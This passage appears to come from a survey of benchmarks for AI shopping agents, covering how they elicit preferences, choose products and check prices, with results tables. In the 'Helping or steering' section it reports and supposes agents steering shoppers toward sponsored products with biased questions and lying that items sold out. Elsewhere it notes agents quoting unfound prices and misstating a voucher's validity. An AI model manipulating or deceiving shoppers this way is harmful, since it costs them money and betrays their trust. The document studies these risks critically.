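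Two benchmarks from 2026, AcCoRD and CoShop, simulate shoppers whose preferences are flexible, impossible to meet or not yet formed. PROCLARE, an older benchmark, is a useful comparison because its shopper can answer almost any question, so it is easy to measure how much the agent's questions help.

### What a question is worth

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProductAgent*, built PROCLARE to test their own shopping agent. The shopper begins by naming only a product category, such as canvas shoes. The agent then repeats three steps:

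1. It looks up products that fit the answers so far and counts which colours, materials, styles and other features they have.
2. It turns the answers into a search query and shows the shopper the best matches.
3. It writes three multiple-choice questions, taking the options from the counts in the first step.

The catalogue holds a million products, and the test consists of 2,000 conversations of five turns each. GPT-3.5 plays the shopper and answers questions using the target product's record. After every turn, the researchers check where the target ranks in the search results. HIT@10 is the share of conversations in which the target makes the top ten. MRR@10, like MemRerank's score, gives less credit the lower the target ranks. If a round of three questions raises HIT@10 from 30% to 42%, the gain is 12 percentage points, but the measure can't show which of the questions helped.

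The agent scored 39.5% on HIT@10 when run with GPT-4. This seems to be an average over all five turns, including the first, when the agent knows only the category and never finds the target. The results improved with every turn, even though the agent increasingly repeated itself.

The questions worked much better when the options came from real products. Without the product counts, the model wrote its questions from general knowledge, and HIT@10 fell from 39.9% to 15.6%. Counts from randomly chosen products brought it back to 39.5%, although the target ranked lower within the top ten. Much of the questions' value in this test therefore seems to come from letting the shopper choose from the catalogue's own words. Plain keyword search also did far better than search by meaning, probably for the same reason.

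The simulated shopper makes the agent's questions look more useful than they would be with an undecided person. In a sample conversation from the 2024 version of Ye and colleagues' paper, the target is a pair of leopard-print canvas shoes. The agent asks about decoration and offers options such as "mesh surface" and "sole". The shopper answers "coffee leopard print, leopard print, round head". The agent had offered none of these details, but they are all in the product record. A person who had typed only "canvas shoes" probably wouldn't have such a precise answer ready.

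### Four kinds of preference in AcCoRD

*AcCoRD* (August 2026) covers shopping and travel booking. The shopping part has 100 scenarios based on WebShop's products, each with about five preferences. For each scenario, the researchers start from a target product, list some of its features as preferences, and turn a few of these into other kinds of preference.

| Kind | Example | When the shopper reveals it |
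|---|---|---|
| Unstated | A runner's shoe size | When the agent asks |
| Soft | Protein powder without genetically modified ingredients | When asked, but admits to being flexible only if the agent has trouble |
| Unachievable | Strawberry protein powder, when no suitable powder comes in strawberry | When asked, but accepts vanilla only if the agent says strawberry is unavailable |
| Triggered | Carbon-fibre plates in running shoes | After the agent mentions a shoe that has them |

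To create an unachievable preference, the researchers invent a plausible value for the shopper to request and keep the target product's real value as the fallback. In the protein-powder scenario, the target is vanilla and the shopper wants strawberry. GPT-5.1 plays the shopper and must not mention vanilla until the agent reports the problem. In the researchers' tests, it accepted the fallback in 97% of the cases where it should have. In 84% of the cases where it mentioned a fallback, it had waited for the agent to report the problem.

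The outcome score is the average satisfaction over all the preferences, or 0 if the agent buys the wrong type of product:

$$
\text{outcome score} = \frac{\text{total satisfaction}}{\text{number of preferences}}
$$

A preference normally earns 1 if the product meets it and 0 if not. A soft preference earns partial credit when the product fails it, and an unachievable one earns 1 if the product matches the fallback. The protein-powder shopper has six preferences: dairy-free, gluten-free, no genetically modified ingredients (soft, worth 0.4 if missed), strawberry flavour (unachievable, with vanilla as the fallback), a budget of $45, and a 19-serving size (triggered). Suppose the agent buys a $40 vanilla powder that is free of dairy and gluten but contains modified ingredients and comes in a 30-serving tub. Its score is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.73. The researchers also report how often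 an agent fully satisfies every preference, and this purchase would not count as a success on that measure.

The table shows the average satisfaction for each kind of preference in completed shopping trips, and the share of all trips with a perfect outcome.

| Model | Unstated | Soft | Unachievable | Triggered | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 26% |
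| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 16% |

Soft preferences look easiest mainly because a miss still earns partial credit. If every miss earned 0.4, GPT-5.1's score of 0.87 would mean it met about 78% of soft preferences, close to its rate for unstated preferences.

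Agents often satisfied unstated preferences without asking about them. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the shopper no messages in at least half of its completed trips, yet scored 0.71. Some preferences, such as a generous budget, are easy to meet by accident, which also happened in EComAgentBench.

The researchers conclude that agents struggle to negotiate over unachievable preferences. The travel results support this better than the shopping results. When shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as well on unachievable preferences as on unstated ones, but when booking travel it scored 0.61 on unachievable preferences and 0.88 on unstated ones. In the travel scenarios, the researchers added an option that meets every preference except the user's fallback, so an agent can't reliably find the right booking without learning what the fallback is. The shopping scenarios have no such option, so an agent that finds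 no strawberry powder may buy vanilla and earn full marks without discussing the change with the user.

Triggered preferences had by far the lowest scores in shopping, partly for reasons other than the agents' skill. The 100 scenarios contain only about 35 of them, and the simulated shopper failed to reveal one in about a fifth of the cases where it should have. The shopper is also meant to reveal the preference only when the agent mentions the exact value. If the agent describes a 30-serving tub, the shopper says nothing about wanting 19 servings, so the agent practically has to find the right product before it can learn of the preference. Discovering a wish for exactly 19 servings also seems unrealistic. In travel, where the agent chooses from about 14 options per booking, the scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.66. Two of the five models did clearly better on triggered preferences than on unachievable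 ones, and GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both.

In a second run, each agent had to state before every step whether it was unsure about the shopper's preferences, and to write to the shopper if it was. This hardly helped. Claude's rate of perfect outcomes in shopping rose from 26% to 29%, while Llama asked so many questions that it finished only 56% of its trips, down from 72%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the shopping results, including its own. Bias towards its own results probably doesn't explain its lead, because it also came first in the travel part, where code does the grading. However, it was only slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 there.

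### How a CoShop shopper forms a preference

In AcCoRD, only the triggered preferences start out unformed, and they make up 7% of its shopping preferences. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) introduces CoShop, in which shoppers begin with opinions on only a few features.

Let $F$ be the set of features that apply to the target product $x^*$, such as its price, colour and fabric. For each feature $f$, the shopper's preferred value is the value the target has, written $\phi_f(x^*)$. But at turn $t$ the shopper has formed a preference on only some of the features, the set $S_t$. Each message from the agent can add to this set:

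$$
S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{f \in F : \text{the message raises } f \text{ in a suitable way}\}
$$

What counts as suitable depends on the type of feature. The three types come from economic research on how consumers judge products:

| Type | Example from fashion | What lets the shopper form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Product category | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | Detachable hood | An example |
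| Credence | Toxin-free certification | An explanation |

The same feature can be a different type for different shoppers. Saracay and colleagues base each simulated shopper on a real customer and check how often that customer bought products that match the target product on the feature. Suppose the target is blue. If the share of blue clothes in the customer's purchases is more than twice the share in the catalogue, colour is a search feature. If the two shares are about equal, colour is an experience feature. If the customer rarely or never bought blue, it is a credence feature. This is a crude guide to what people know, since someone who has never bought a yellow jumper doesn't need a technical explanation to decide whether they like yellow.

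Suppose the target is a blue jumper and colour is an experience feature. The shopper initially knows only that they want a women's jumper for under $40, so $S_1$ contains the category, gender and price. The agent asks, "What colour do you want?" The shopper replies that they don't know yet, so $S_2$ is the same as $S_1$ and the agent has used one of its turns.

Suppose the agent instead shows a red jumper and a blue one and names their colours. This adds colour to the set, and the shopper replies that they do care about colour after all and would like blue. The agent can then search for blue jumpers, and the shopper can later tell the right jumper from a similar grey one among the recommendations. If the agent had shown the two jumpers without naming their colours, nothing would have changed, because the simulated shopper sees only the text.

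A small study with people supports the basic idea. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater they might buy. For each feature, participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. The study has no comparison group, so some participants might have answered anyway when asked a second time.

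### Team accuracy

A CoShop episode begins with a conversation of up to five turns. The agent may ask 20 questions, show the shopper ten products and retrieve 50 from the catalogue. It then does its main research without the shopper, retrieving up to 250 products, and writes a report recommending five. The shopper picks one, using only the report and the preferences they have formed by then.

Team accuracy is the share of episodes in which the shopper picks the target. The agent has to include the target in its five recommendations and leave the shopper informed enough to recognise it. The measure is strict, because choosing a different blue jumper that would suit the shopper equally well counts as a failure.

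CoShop covers fashion, films and books, with 100 shoppers in each. The table gives the results in per cent, and its first two columns of figures are for fashion only.

| Model | Preferences formed | Target in top five | Team accuracy, fashion | Team accuracy, films | Team accuracy, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 65 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54 | 49 | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 45 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
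| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 44 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 32 | 26 | 23 | 8 |

Most of the difficulty comes from learning the shopper's preferences through conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% accuracy when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% in the normal test. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when it could learn any preference by asking a question, and 27.7% when the shopper needed an example or an explanation of some features.

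GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the best average because it did well on films and books. It typically used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and did more research on its own. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the shopper to confirm something they had already made clear. In one conversation about a film, it asked whether a mystery was a hard requirement or only a strong preference, when it could have shown a few mysteries.

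Fuller descriptions of the examples helped most. Agents often showed a product but described only the features the shopper had already asked for. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. The simulated shopper can take in dozens of features at once, so a real shopper would probably gain less from such long descriptions.

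Both models tested with the shopper's purchase or rating history scored lower with it than without it in all three domains. Shoppers also formed fewer preferences, possibly because the models relied on the history when they should have been talking to them.

The agents almost never explained a feature, even though they were told that some shoppers would need this. Saracay and colleagues count this as a failure of the models, but the setup may be partly responsible. The agent was told to keep its messages brief and to "briefly explain" unfamiliar features. The simulated shopper, however, recognises an explanation only if it is at least a paragraph long, so an agent that explained lug depth in one clear sentence would have got no credit.

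### Helping or steering

An agent that helps people form preferences also influences which preferences they form. If it earned a commission on red jumpers, it could show mostly red ones, or ask about softness because those jumpers are soft.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether a biased question alone can change what a shopping agent recommends. In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but the other is much better on a third feature. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper truthfully says comfort, and a separate model, which doesn't know about the sponsorship, recommends the comfortable pair. If the shopper cares most about the third feature, this is the wrong choice, but nothing in the conversation reveals that.

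Across 40 simulated cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a biased one. The biased questions led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. Li had told the model to leave out the rival product's main strength. Telling it only that the platform would benefit from a sale changed nothing. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of steering works, but not that agents do it unprompted.

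In CoShop, an agent that steered the shopper by raising only the features that favour a sponsored product would leave them with an incomplete set of preferences, which would lower team accuracy. Careless product descriptions would also lower it, so a low score wouldn't distinguish the two. To do that, researchers could run each episode twice with a different product sponsored, as Li did, and compare which features the agent raises.

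An agent in CoShop can't directly change what the shopper prefers, because the shopper's preferred colour is always the target's colour. If the target is a blue jumper, the shopper will still ask for blue after the agent shows only red ones, whereas a real shopper might start to like red.

The shoppers in AcCoRD can't acquire new tastes either, but an agent could lie to them. If it falsely claims that every powder without modified ingredients has sold out, the shopper will admit to being flexible, and the agent can sell them another powder and still earn 0.4 on that preference. The score would be a little lower but wouldn't show that the agent had lied. The researchers acknowledge that they don't measure whether the shopper trusts the agent.

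Detecting a change in someone's preferences is harder still, because there may be no earlier preference to compare with. Two people with no view on colour could see different jumpers, come to like different colours and both be happy with what they bought, so asking whether they were satisfied might reveal nothing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people choosing eBooks. According to Li's summary, a chatbot that actively promoted sponsored books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. But when participants were offered a dollar in place of their book, those who had talked to the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep the book.

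## Visa's benchmark: finding every need, and doing so repeatedly

In AcCoRD, an agent can buy the vanilla protein powder and earn full marks without discussing flavour with the shopper. Visa (2026) tried to rule out such lucky guesses in its Agentic Commerce Benchmark, released on 5 November. An agent passes a run only if it uncovers every requirement defined for the task and then makes the right decision. If no product fits, the right decision is to buy nothing.

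Visa tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping scenarios, with three attempts at each, for a total of 45 runs per model and 990 overall. Another AI agent played the customer. Visa doesn't mention a stored profile in its announcement, so the agents apparently had to learn every hidden requirement through conversation. Visa also doesn't explain there how the grader decides that an agent has uncovered a requirement, so it is unclear, for example, whether an agent gets credit when the customer mentions a games console in passing.

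### The television scenario

In one scenario, the customer asks for help choosing a television. They mention that a relative has recommended a brand and that they have a membership with a third-party supplier. They don't mention their budget, the video formats they need or what they want for gaming.

The customer needs HDR10+ for family videos and, according to *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), may also need Dolby Vision. These are rival formats for video with greater contrast and richer colour, and some televisions support only one. An agent that treats the relative's brand as settled could therefore choose a television that can't play the family videos properly.

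Under Visa's rule, the episode could end in several ways:

| What the agent uncovered | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Bought a television that fits | Pass |
| Everything except the gaming needs | Bought the same television | Fail |
| Everything | Bought a television without HDR10+ | Fail |
| Everything, and no television fits | Bought nothing | Pass |
| Everything except the budget, and no television fits | Bought nothing | Fail |

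In the second row, the agent fails even though the customer gets a suitable television. EComAgentBench would accept that purchase. Visa's rule is better at measuring whether an agent understood the customer, but it can penalise an agent for skipping a question that couldn't change the recommendation. Asking about the child's console would be such a question if every television in the shop worked with it.

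The rule also favours agents that work through a long checklist, which the impatient shoppers in RealWorldShop would have disliked. But Roberts writes that the agent has to obtain the missing information "in a reasonable time", so there seems to be some limit on how long it can take.

### Deciding not to buy

Several earlier benchmarks encourage the agent to choose a product even when it has found nothing suitable. ShopSimulator gives a score of 0 to an agent that buys nothing, and EComAgentBench requires exactly one recommendation. Guessing therefore doesn't lower the agent's score in those tests, whereas a real customer would have to return an unsuitable product.

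The option matters more in Visa's test the more of the 15 scenarios have no suitable product, but the announcement doesn't give that number. An agent that always bought something could pass at most 80% of its runs if there were three such scenarios, and at most 93% if there were only one.

An agent also has options between buying a product and abandoning the purchase. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which studies when an agent should complete a purchase on its own, the agent can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to the checkout or buy it. It can also look for more information, ask the user or stop. When an agent is fairly sure about a television, putting it in the cart and waiting for the user's approval would often be sensible.

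An agent's willingness to buy probably depends on its instructions too. The main prompt in that paper describes a user who wants a completed purchase and no interruptions "unless truly necessary". Another version leaves out this delegation. The first prompt gives the agent an obvious reason to buy when in doubt, so any count of bad purchases reflects the test's instructions as well as the model.

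### What the failures consisted of

Across all models, 566 of the 990 runs (57.2%) passed and 424 failed. Visa reports that 54% of the failed runs, or about 229, ended in a purchase. So the agent bought something but failed in roughly 23% of all runs.

The share of purchases that came from failed runs matters more to customers. That share is 29% if every passing run ended in a purchase, and higher if some agents passed by correctly declining to buy.

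Some of these purchases may have been suitable, because Visa counts two kinds of failure together. In one, the agent buys a product that doesn't meet the requirements it identified. In the other, it buys before uncovering every requirement, but the product may still suit the customer. Separate figures would show how often agents buy the wrong product.

The remaining 195 or so failures ended without a purchase. Roberts reports that some agents failed to suggest anything suitable. Others may have been right not to buy but asked too few questions to justify that decision. These failures waste the customer's time but cost no money.

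The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Visa presents this as evidence that agents do better when they learn more about the customer. That is plausible, but part of the link comes from the scoring rule. A run passes only if the agent uncovers every hidden requirement, so an agent that does this in half its runs can't pass more than half, however well it chooses products.

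A more informative figure would be how often an agent chose correctly once it had uncovered every need. If this were 95%, developers should work on questioning, but if it were 70%, they should also work on searching and comparing. In RealWorldShop, agents asked fairly good questions but used the answers poorly, so it would be useful to know whether the newer models in Visa's test have the same problem.

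Price made a smaller difference. The five models that cost the most per run passed 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

Slightly different results appeared in Taiwan a week after the launch. 蘇 gives a pass rate of 56.6%, or six fewer passes. The best and worst scores are the same, but the five models that uncovered the most average 68% instead of 70.2%, about five fewer passes. A change to one or two models' results could explain this, though neither version mentions one. The gap is too small to affect the conclusions here.

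### Passing the same test three times

Someone who relies on a shopping agent wants it to work every time, so Visa also reports how often a model passed all three attempts at a scenario. This happened in 113 of the 330 combinations of model and scenario (34.2%).

This kind of score became well known through τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the software company Sierra published in 2024. They tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The model worded the customer's messages differently each time, so an agent could solve a problem once and fail when the same problem was phrased another way.

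Researchers often report how likely a model is to succeed at least once in several attempts, as Gulati and colleagues did in their study of when to ask. That makes sense if someone can pick out the good attempt afterwards, but a shopper can't buy three televisions and keep the best. Yao and Shinn's team instead measured the chance that all of $k$ attempts succeed. If an agent passes $c$ of its $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

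$$
\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}
$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only passes. If an agent passes six of eight attempts at a task, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only passes, so the estimate is 36%. The researchers then average over all tasks. With three attempts and $k = 3$, as in Visa's test, each task counts as 1 if all three attempts pass and 0 otherwise.

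GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved fewer than half of the tasks in τ-bench. In the shop tasks, its estimated chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

### Why the figure is 34% and not 19%

If every run in Visa's test had the same 57.2% chance of passing, three passes in a row would happen 18.7% of the time (0.572³). The actual figure is almost twice as high because some combinations of model and scenario are much easier than others.

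Suppose that agents pass half of the scenarios 90% of the time and the other half 24% of the time. The average pass rate is 57%, about the same as in Visa's benchmark. The chance of passing all three attempts is 73% in the easy half and 1% in the hard half, so nearly all the scenarios passed three times are easy ones. The average across both halves is 37%.

Differences between the models account for only part of the gap. Roberts reports that the sixth-best model passed 64% of its runs, so most of the models scored between 29% and 64%. If each model were equally likely to pass every scenario, even the widest spread of scores that fits the published results would raise the expected figure only to about 25%. Some scenarios must therefore have been much easier than others for individual models. Part of the apparent inconsistency in the 34.2% arises because some scenarios are too hard for many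 of the agents.

The results still support Visa's statement that models often failed scenarios they had already passed. The 113 perfect sets account for 339 of the 566 passes. The other 227 came in scenarios where the same model failed at least once. Depending on how those 227 were distributed, a model that had passed a scenario failed another attempt at it between 20% and 38% of the time. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, which could reveal more in one conversation than in another.

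The 34.2% is for repeating the same task three times, so it doesn't directly describe the experience of a customer who buys a television, then a laptop, then a hair dryer. Those are three different tasks, and one of them may be hard. An agent that passes 57.2% of runs overall has about a 19% chance of getting through three scenarios picked at random. For the two best models, which pass 82.2% of runs, the chance is about 56%.

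### How much 45 runs can show

Roberts names the joint winners as versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, evidently Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, though the article garbles both names. A Claude model came third. The table shows how many runs each of these models passed and the range of true pass rates reasonably compatible with that result (a 95% confidence interval).

| Model | Runs passed, out of 45 | Score | Plausible range |
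|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Muse, joint first | 37 each | 82.2% | 69–91% |
| Claude, third | 34 | 76% | 61–86% |
| OpenAI, sixth | 29 | 64% | 50–77% |
| Lowest-scoring model | 13 | 28.9% | 18–43% |

Only three runs separate the winners from third place, so the order at the top could easily change if Visa repeated the test. Even the eight-run lead over the OpenAI model is weak evidence that the winners are better. Two equally good models would show a gap that large about once in twenty comparisons, and there are 231 possible comparisons among the 22 models. The difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

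These ranges are also too narrow for predicting how a model would handle new shopping tasks, because the 45 runs cover only 15 scenarios. If all three attempts at a scenario always had the same result, they would provide no more evidence than 15 runs, and the range for the winners would widen to 57–94%. The right range is somewhere between that and the original one. A single model's score for repeated success is even less certain because it is based on only 15 results.

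The averages over all 22 models describe this test more reliably, but they depend on the same few tasks. According to Roberts, the agents shopped for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. All three are electrical goods with specifications an agent can look up. People also buy televisions and laptops rarely and spend a lot on them, so they may be willing to answer many questions. An agent buying shampoo or a winter coat would need to ask fewer questions or different ones.

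Visa lets the public try the test on its website, but the announcement gives no human pass rate, which would help show how hard the scenarios are. That rate might be well below 100%, since even human experts failed many of WebShop's simpler tasks.

### Visa's interest in the results

Visa earns money from payments and sells products meant to make purchases by AI agents safer. In the announcement, Visa discusses the agents' errors, then the public's low trust in AI payments, and then Visa Intelligent Commerce, its set of products for this market. In a separate article on its Trust Index survey, Visa reports that the share of US consumers who trust AI with payments rises from 23% to 61% when Visa secures the transaction.

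Secure payment can stop a thief from using the customer's card, but it doesn't prevent most of the failures in the benchmark, such as an agent missing the customer's need for HDR10+. The benchmark covers finding and choosing a product, and Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement later.

In an August list of the website's features, written before the benchmark was public, Ora (2026) also describes a form that companies can use to request an "Agent Score" evaluation of their own website. Each request creates a sales lead for Visa's staff.

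It is unclear which way these interests would push the results. High failure rates help sell safeguards, but they could also put people off shopping agents. Visa wants mass adoption but still sees few purchases by agents, as Hobart-Williams reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). The announcement denies that agents are unready for commerce and cites the best models' scores.

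Visa also works with some of the companies it tests. Visa will provide payment authorisation and fraud monitoring for purchases through ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2026). There is no sign that this helped OpenAI, whose model came sixth. Replays of the agents' attempts are on the website, so outsiders can at least look for questionable grades.

Anyone can study the scenarios, and Visa has shared the benchmark with leading model developers for feedback. There are only 15 scenarios, so before a later round a developer could train a model to ask about details such as HDR10+ and return windows without making it better at questioning customers in general. Visa could avoid this by writing new scenarios for each round and keeping them private until the round is over.

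The headline calls the benchmark "First-of-Its-Kind", and Roberts repeats the phrase, but a footnote in the announcement is much narrower. It describes the first benchmark for AI shopping agents in which a run passes only if the agent discovers every defined requirement and correctly decides whether to buy. That narrower claim may well be true. ShopSimulator and EComAgentBench had already tested hidden requirements in shopping, and AppWorld-UL requires agents to ask every necessary question in everyday app tasks, but none combines both conditions in a shopping test where the right answer can be to buy nothing.

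## ShoppingBench, MMShopBench and ShoppingComp: checking price, product facts and safety

An agent that knows every requirement can still buy the wrong product. It may overlook a specification, apply an invalid discount or repeat an unconfirmed claim. ShoppingBench, MMShopBench and ShoppingComp test whether agents check such details, without requiring them to ask the shopper anything. In ShoppingBench and ShoppingComp, the first message states or implies every requirement, while in MMShopBench the agent takes over a conversation in which the shopper has already explained what they want.

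### Vouchers and budgets in ShoppingBench

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ShoppingBench*, used more than 2.5 million products from Lazada. (Several of them later worked on Shopping Companion Bench.) They picked target products and had GPT-4.1 write 3,310 requests based on the product records, keeping 900 for testing. The requests are of four types:

- **Product:** find one item with the stated features.
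- **Knowledge:** answer a factual question first, then find a product related to the answer.
- **One seller:** find a shop that sells all of two to four items.
- **Voucher:** find up to four items whose total, after any valid discount, is within a budget.

A program compares each recommended product with its target:

$$
r = \frac{\text{title similar} + \text{price in range} + \text{features matched}}{2 + \text{features of the target}}
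$$

The first two terms are each 1 or 0. An episode succeeds if every product scores 1 and the purchase meets the condition for its type, such as staying within the budget.

In one voucher task, the shopper wants four pet supplements for at most 2,601 pesos. A voucher takes off 392 pesos, but only if the products come from one shop and cost more than 2,368 in total. GPT-4.1 recommends these:

| Supplement | Price | Shop |
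|---|---|---|
| Cat multivitamin | 599.00 | A |
| Bladder health | 750.00 | A |
| High-protein recovery | 799.00 | A |
| Gold supplement | 576.72 | B |
| Total | 2,724.72 | |

GPT-4.1 subtracts the voucher, gets 2,332.72 and tells the shopper that everything comes from the same shop. The subtraction is right, but the voucher isn't valid because the three products from shop A cost 2,148, which is 220 short of the threshold. The shopper would pay the full 2,724.72 and exceed the budget by about 124 pesos.

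A suitable fourth product from shop A costing more than 220 pesos and no more than 845 would have solved the problem. GPT-4.1 had already opened the page of the one in the answer key. This request states the one-shop rule, unlike the printed request in Shopping Companion's bundle task, so the mistake is clearly the agent's.

The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Product | Knowledge | One seller | Voucher | All tasks |
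|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 46.4 | 30.4 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | 42.0 | 51.3 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 39.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 60.8 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 33.2 | 48.7 |

GPT-4.1 stayed within the budget in 82% of voucher tasks but succeeded in only 30.4%, so at least about three-quarters of its failures came from wrong products rather than overspending. The 82% slightly overstates how well it budgeted, because an agent can also save money by leaving out a product. When the researchers read 60 of GPT-4.1's failed episodes from all four task types, the most common problem was a missing or mismatched product feature.

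GPT-4.1 stayed within budget in 82% of voucher tasks when it reasoned in writing and 62% when it did not. Written reasoning did not help with single-product tasks, where success was two points higher without it.

Three people also attempted 200 of the tasks with the same tools. They did noticeably better than the models but made mistakes on the harder types of task, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

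Some errors also come from the benchmark. The program rejected a pair of jeans labelled "high waist" because the target's label was "high". In one knowledge task, the agent has to work out what Kunihiko Kodaira studied on entering Kyoto Imperial University in 1922. The listed answer is physics, but Kodaira was a famous mathematician born in 1915. GPT-4.1 failed the task for recommending a mathematics textbook.

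### Several coupons at once

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses harder discounts. Each of its 291 tasks calls for a basket of items, such as a group meal or a phone with matching accessories, and comes with five or six coupons. About 70% of the coupons cannot be combined with certain others.

Suppose a shopper can use only one of two coupons. The first takes 50 yuan off orders above 400 yuan, and the second takes 15% off, up to 45 yuan. For a basket of 420 yuan, the first saves more. If the agent swaps in an item that is 30 yuan cheaper, the total falls to 390 yuan and only the second coupon applies. The agent therefore has to compare the coupons again whenever the basket changes.

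The JD.com researchers had an agent assemble a workable basket before they created the coupons, the budget and the request, so each task has a solution. The tested agent may propose a different basket. Code calculates the bill, including delivery, and checks that the coupons are valid together, that no better combination exists for that basket, and that the total fits the budget. A judge model decides whether the products suit the request, whether the answer is well presented and whether its prices are correct.

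GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in 61.2% of tasks. It passed each of the four parts (products, coupons and budget, presentation, stated prices) in 84% to 92% of tasks, but its failures on different parts rarely occurred in the same task, so its overall success rate was lower. With its reasoning mode off, it chose the best coupons in 39% of tasks instead of 94%, and overall success fell to 14.4%.

Turning on reasoning made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, worse, lowering its score from 12.4% to 5.2%. It also used the calculator less, with calls per task falling from 4.2 to 1.2, and made more arithmetic errors. Li and colleagues suspect that it was doing arithmetic in its reasoning instead of using the calculator.

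The overall score includes presentation, so it can understate how well a model handles the purchase itself. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning off satisfied the coupon and budget rules in 76% of tasks and the product requirements in 77%, but only 20% of its answers met the presentation standards, and its overall success rate was 11.3%.

Long lists of requirements also make complete success difficult. A task has nearly 11 product requirements on average, and agents failed roughly 5% to 7% of them. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of failing each requirement, it would meet all the requirements in a list of ten only about 60% of the time. Agents most often failed requirements about how products go together, such as whether an accessory fits the phone.

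### When checking has a price

These tests don't charge agents for opening another product page. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University that did. Eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each fact separately, including the package weight.

The weight matters because a cheaper package can cost more per gram. A 250-gram bag at $8 costs $3.20 per 100 grams, while a 500-gram bag at $14 costs $2.80. The table shows the percentage of times the models chose the lowest unit price.

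| Instruction | Free checks | $10 per check |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89 | 29 |
| Lowest price per weight | 94 | 83 |

When the goal was vague and checks were costly, the models often didn't ask for the weight, so they couldn't have calculated the unit price. This may be reasonable, since nobody would pay $10 to save a dollar on coffee, and a vague instruction doesn't tell the agent that the unit price matters more than the fee. The high figure for the specific instruction is more useful in practice because it suggests that shoppers who care about the unit price should say so.

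The fee is artificial, though real checks take time and computing power. The experiment also listed dollars and cents as separate facts. Wadi and Ma repeated part of it with the price as a single fact, and the models could still omit the weight. The results don't show how often commercial agents skip such checks.

Research described in The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) suggests that some chatbots confidently quote a price when they haven't found one. ComboShoppingBench checks for this kind of error by comparing the amounts in the agent's answer with the recalculated bill. GPT-5.5 passed this check in 90% of tasks.

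### Rejecting a product for lack of evidence

Code can verify a price, but many requirements depend on a listing's text or images. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such requirements in *MMShopBench*, using real conversations from a shopping assistant in June and July 2026. They sampled 10,000 conversations that included both text and a photo, then had annotators with shopping expertise examine 400 in which the person wanted to find a product.

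For each conversation, the annotators recorded what the shopper wanted to buy, the mandatory requirements and at least one product that met them. The researchers removed conversations with sensitive content or no suitable product, which left 289. In one, the shopper sends a close-up of an electric tricycle's frame and asks for a storage box to mount on it. In another, the photo shows a kettle, but the shopper is interested in the wooden tray behind it.

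The agent reads the conversation up to the point where the shopper's requirements are complete, usually around the fourth turn, and cannot ask the shopper anything further. It can search a fixed catalogue of 100,000 products using words or part of a photo, and it returns a ranked list.

A product counts as suitable only if the evidence supports every mandatory requirement. GPT-5.5 acts as the judge, using the product's images, title, attributes, options and any text in the pictures. Applied to waterproof running shoes, the rule would work like this:

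| Evidence about waterproofing | Decision |
|---|---|
| The attributes list a waterproof membrane | Accept, if the shoe meets the other requirements |
| The description warns against wet conditions | Reject |
| The listing doesn't mention water | Reject |

The shoe in the last row might be waterproof, but the agent has no basis for promising that it is. Likewise, if a listing doesn't give an essential measurement, the agent's instructions require it to treat that measurement as unknown and not to make the product its main recommendation.

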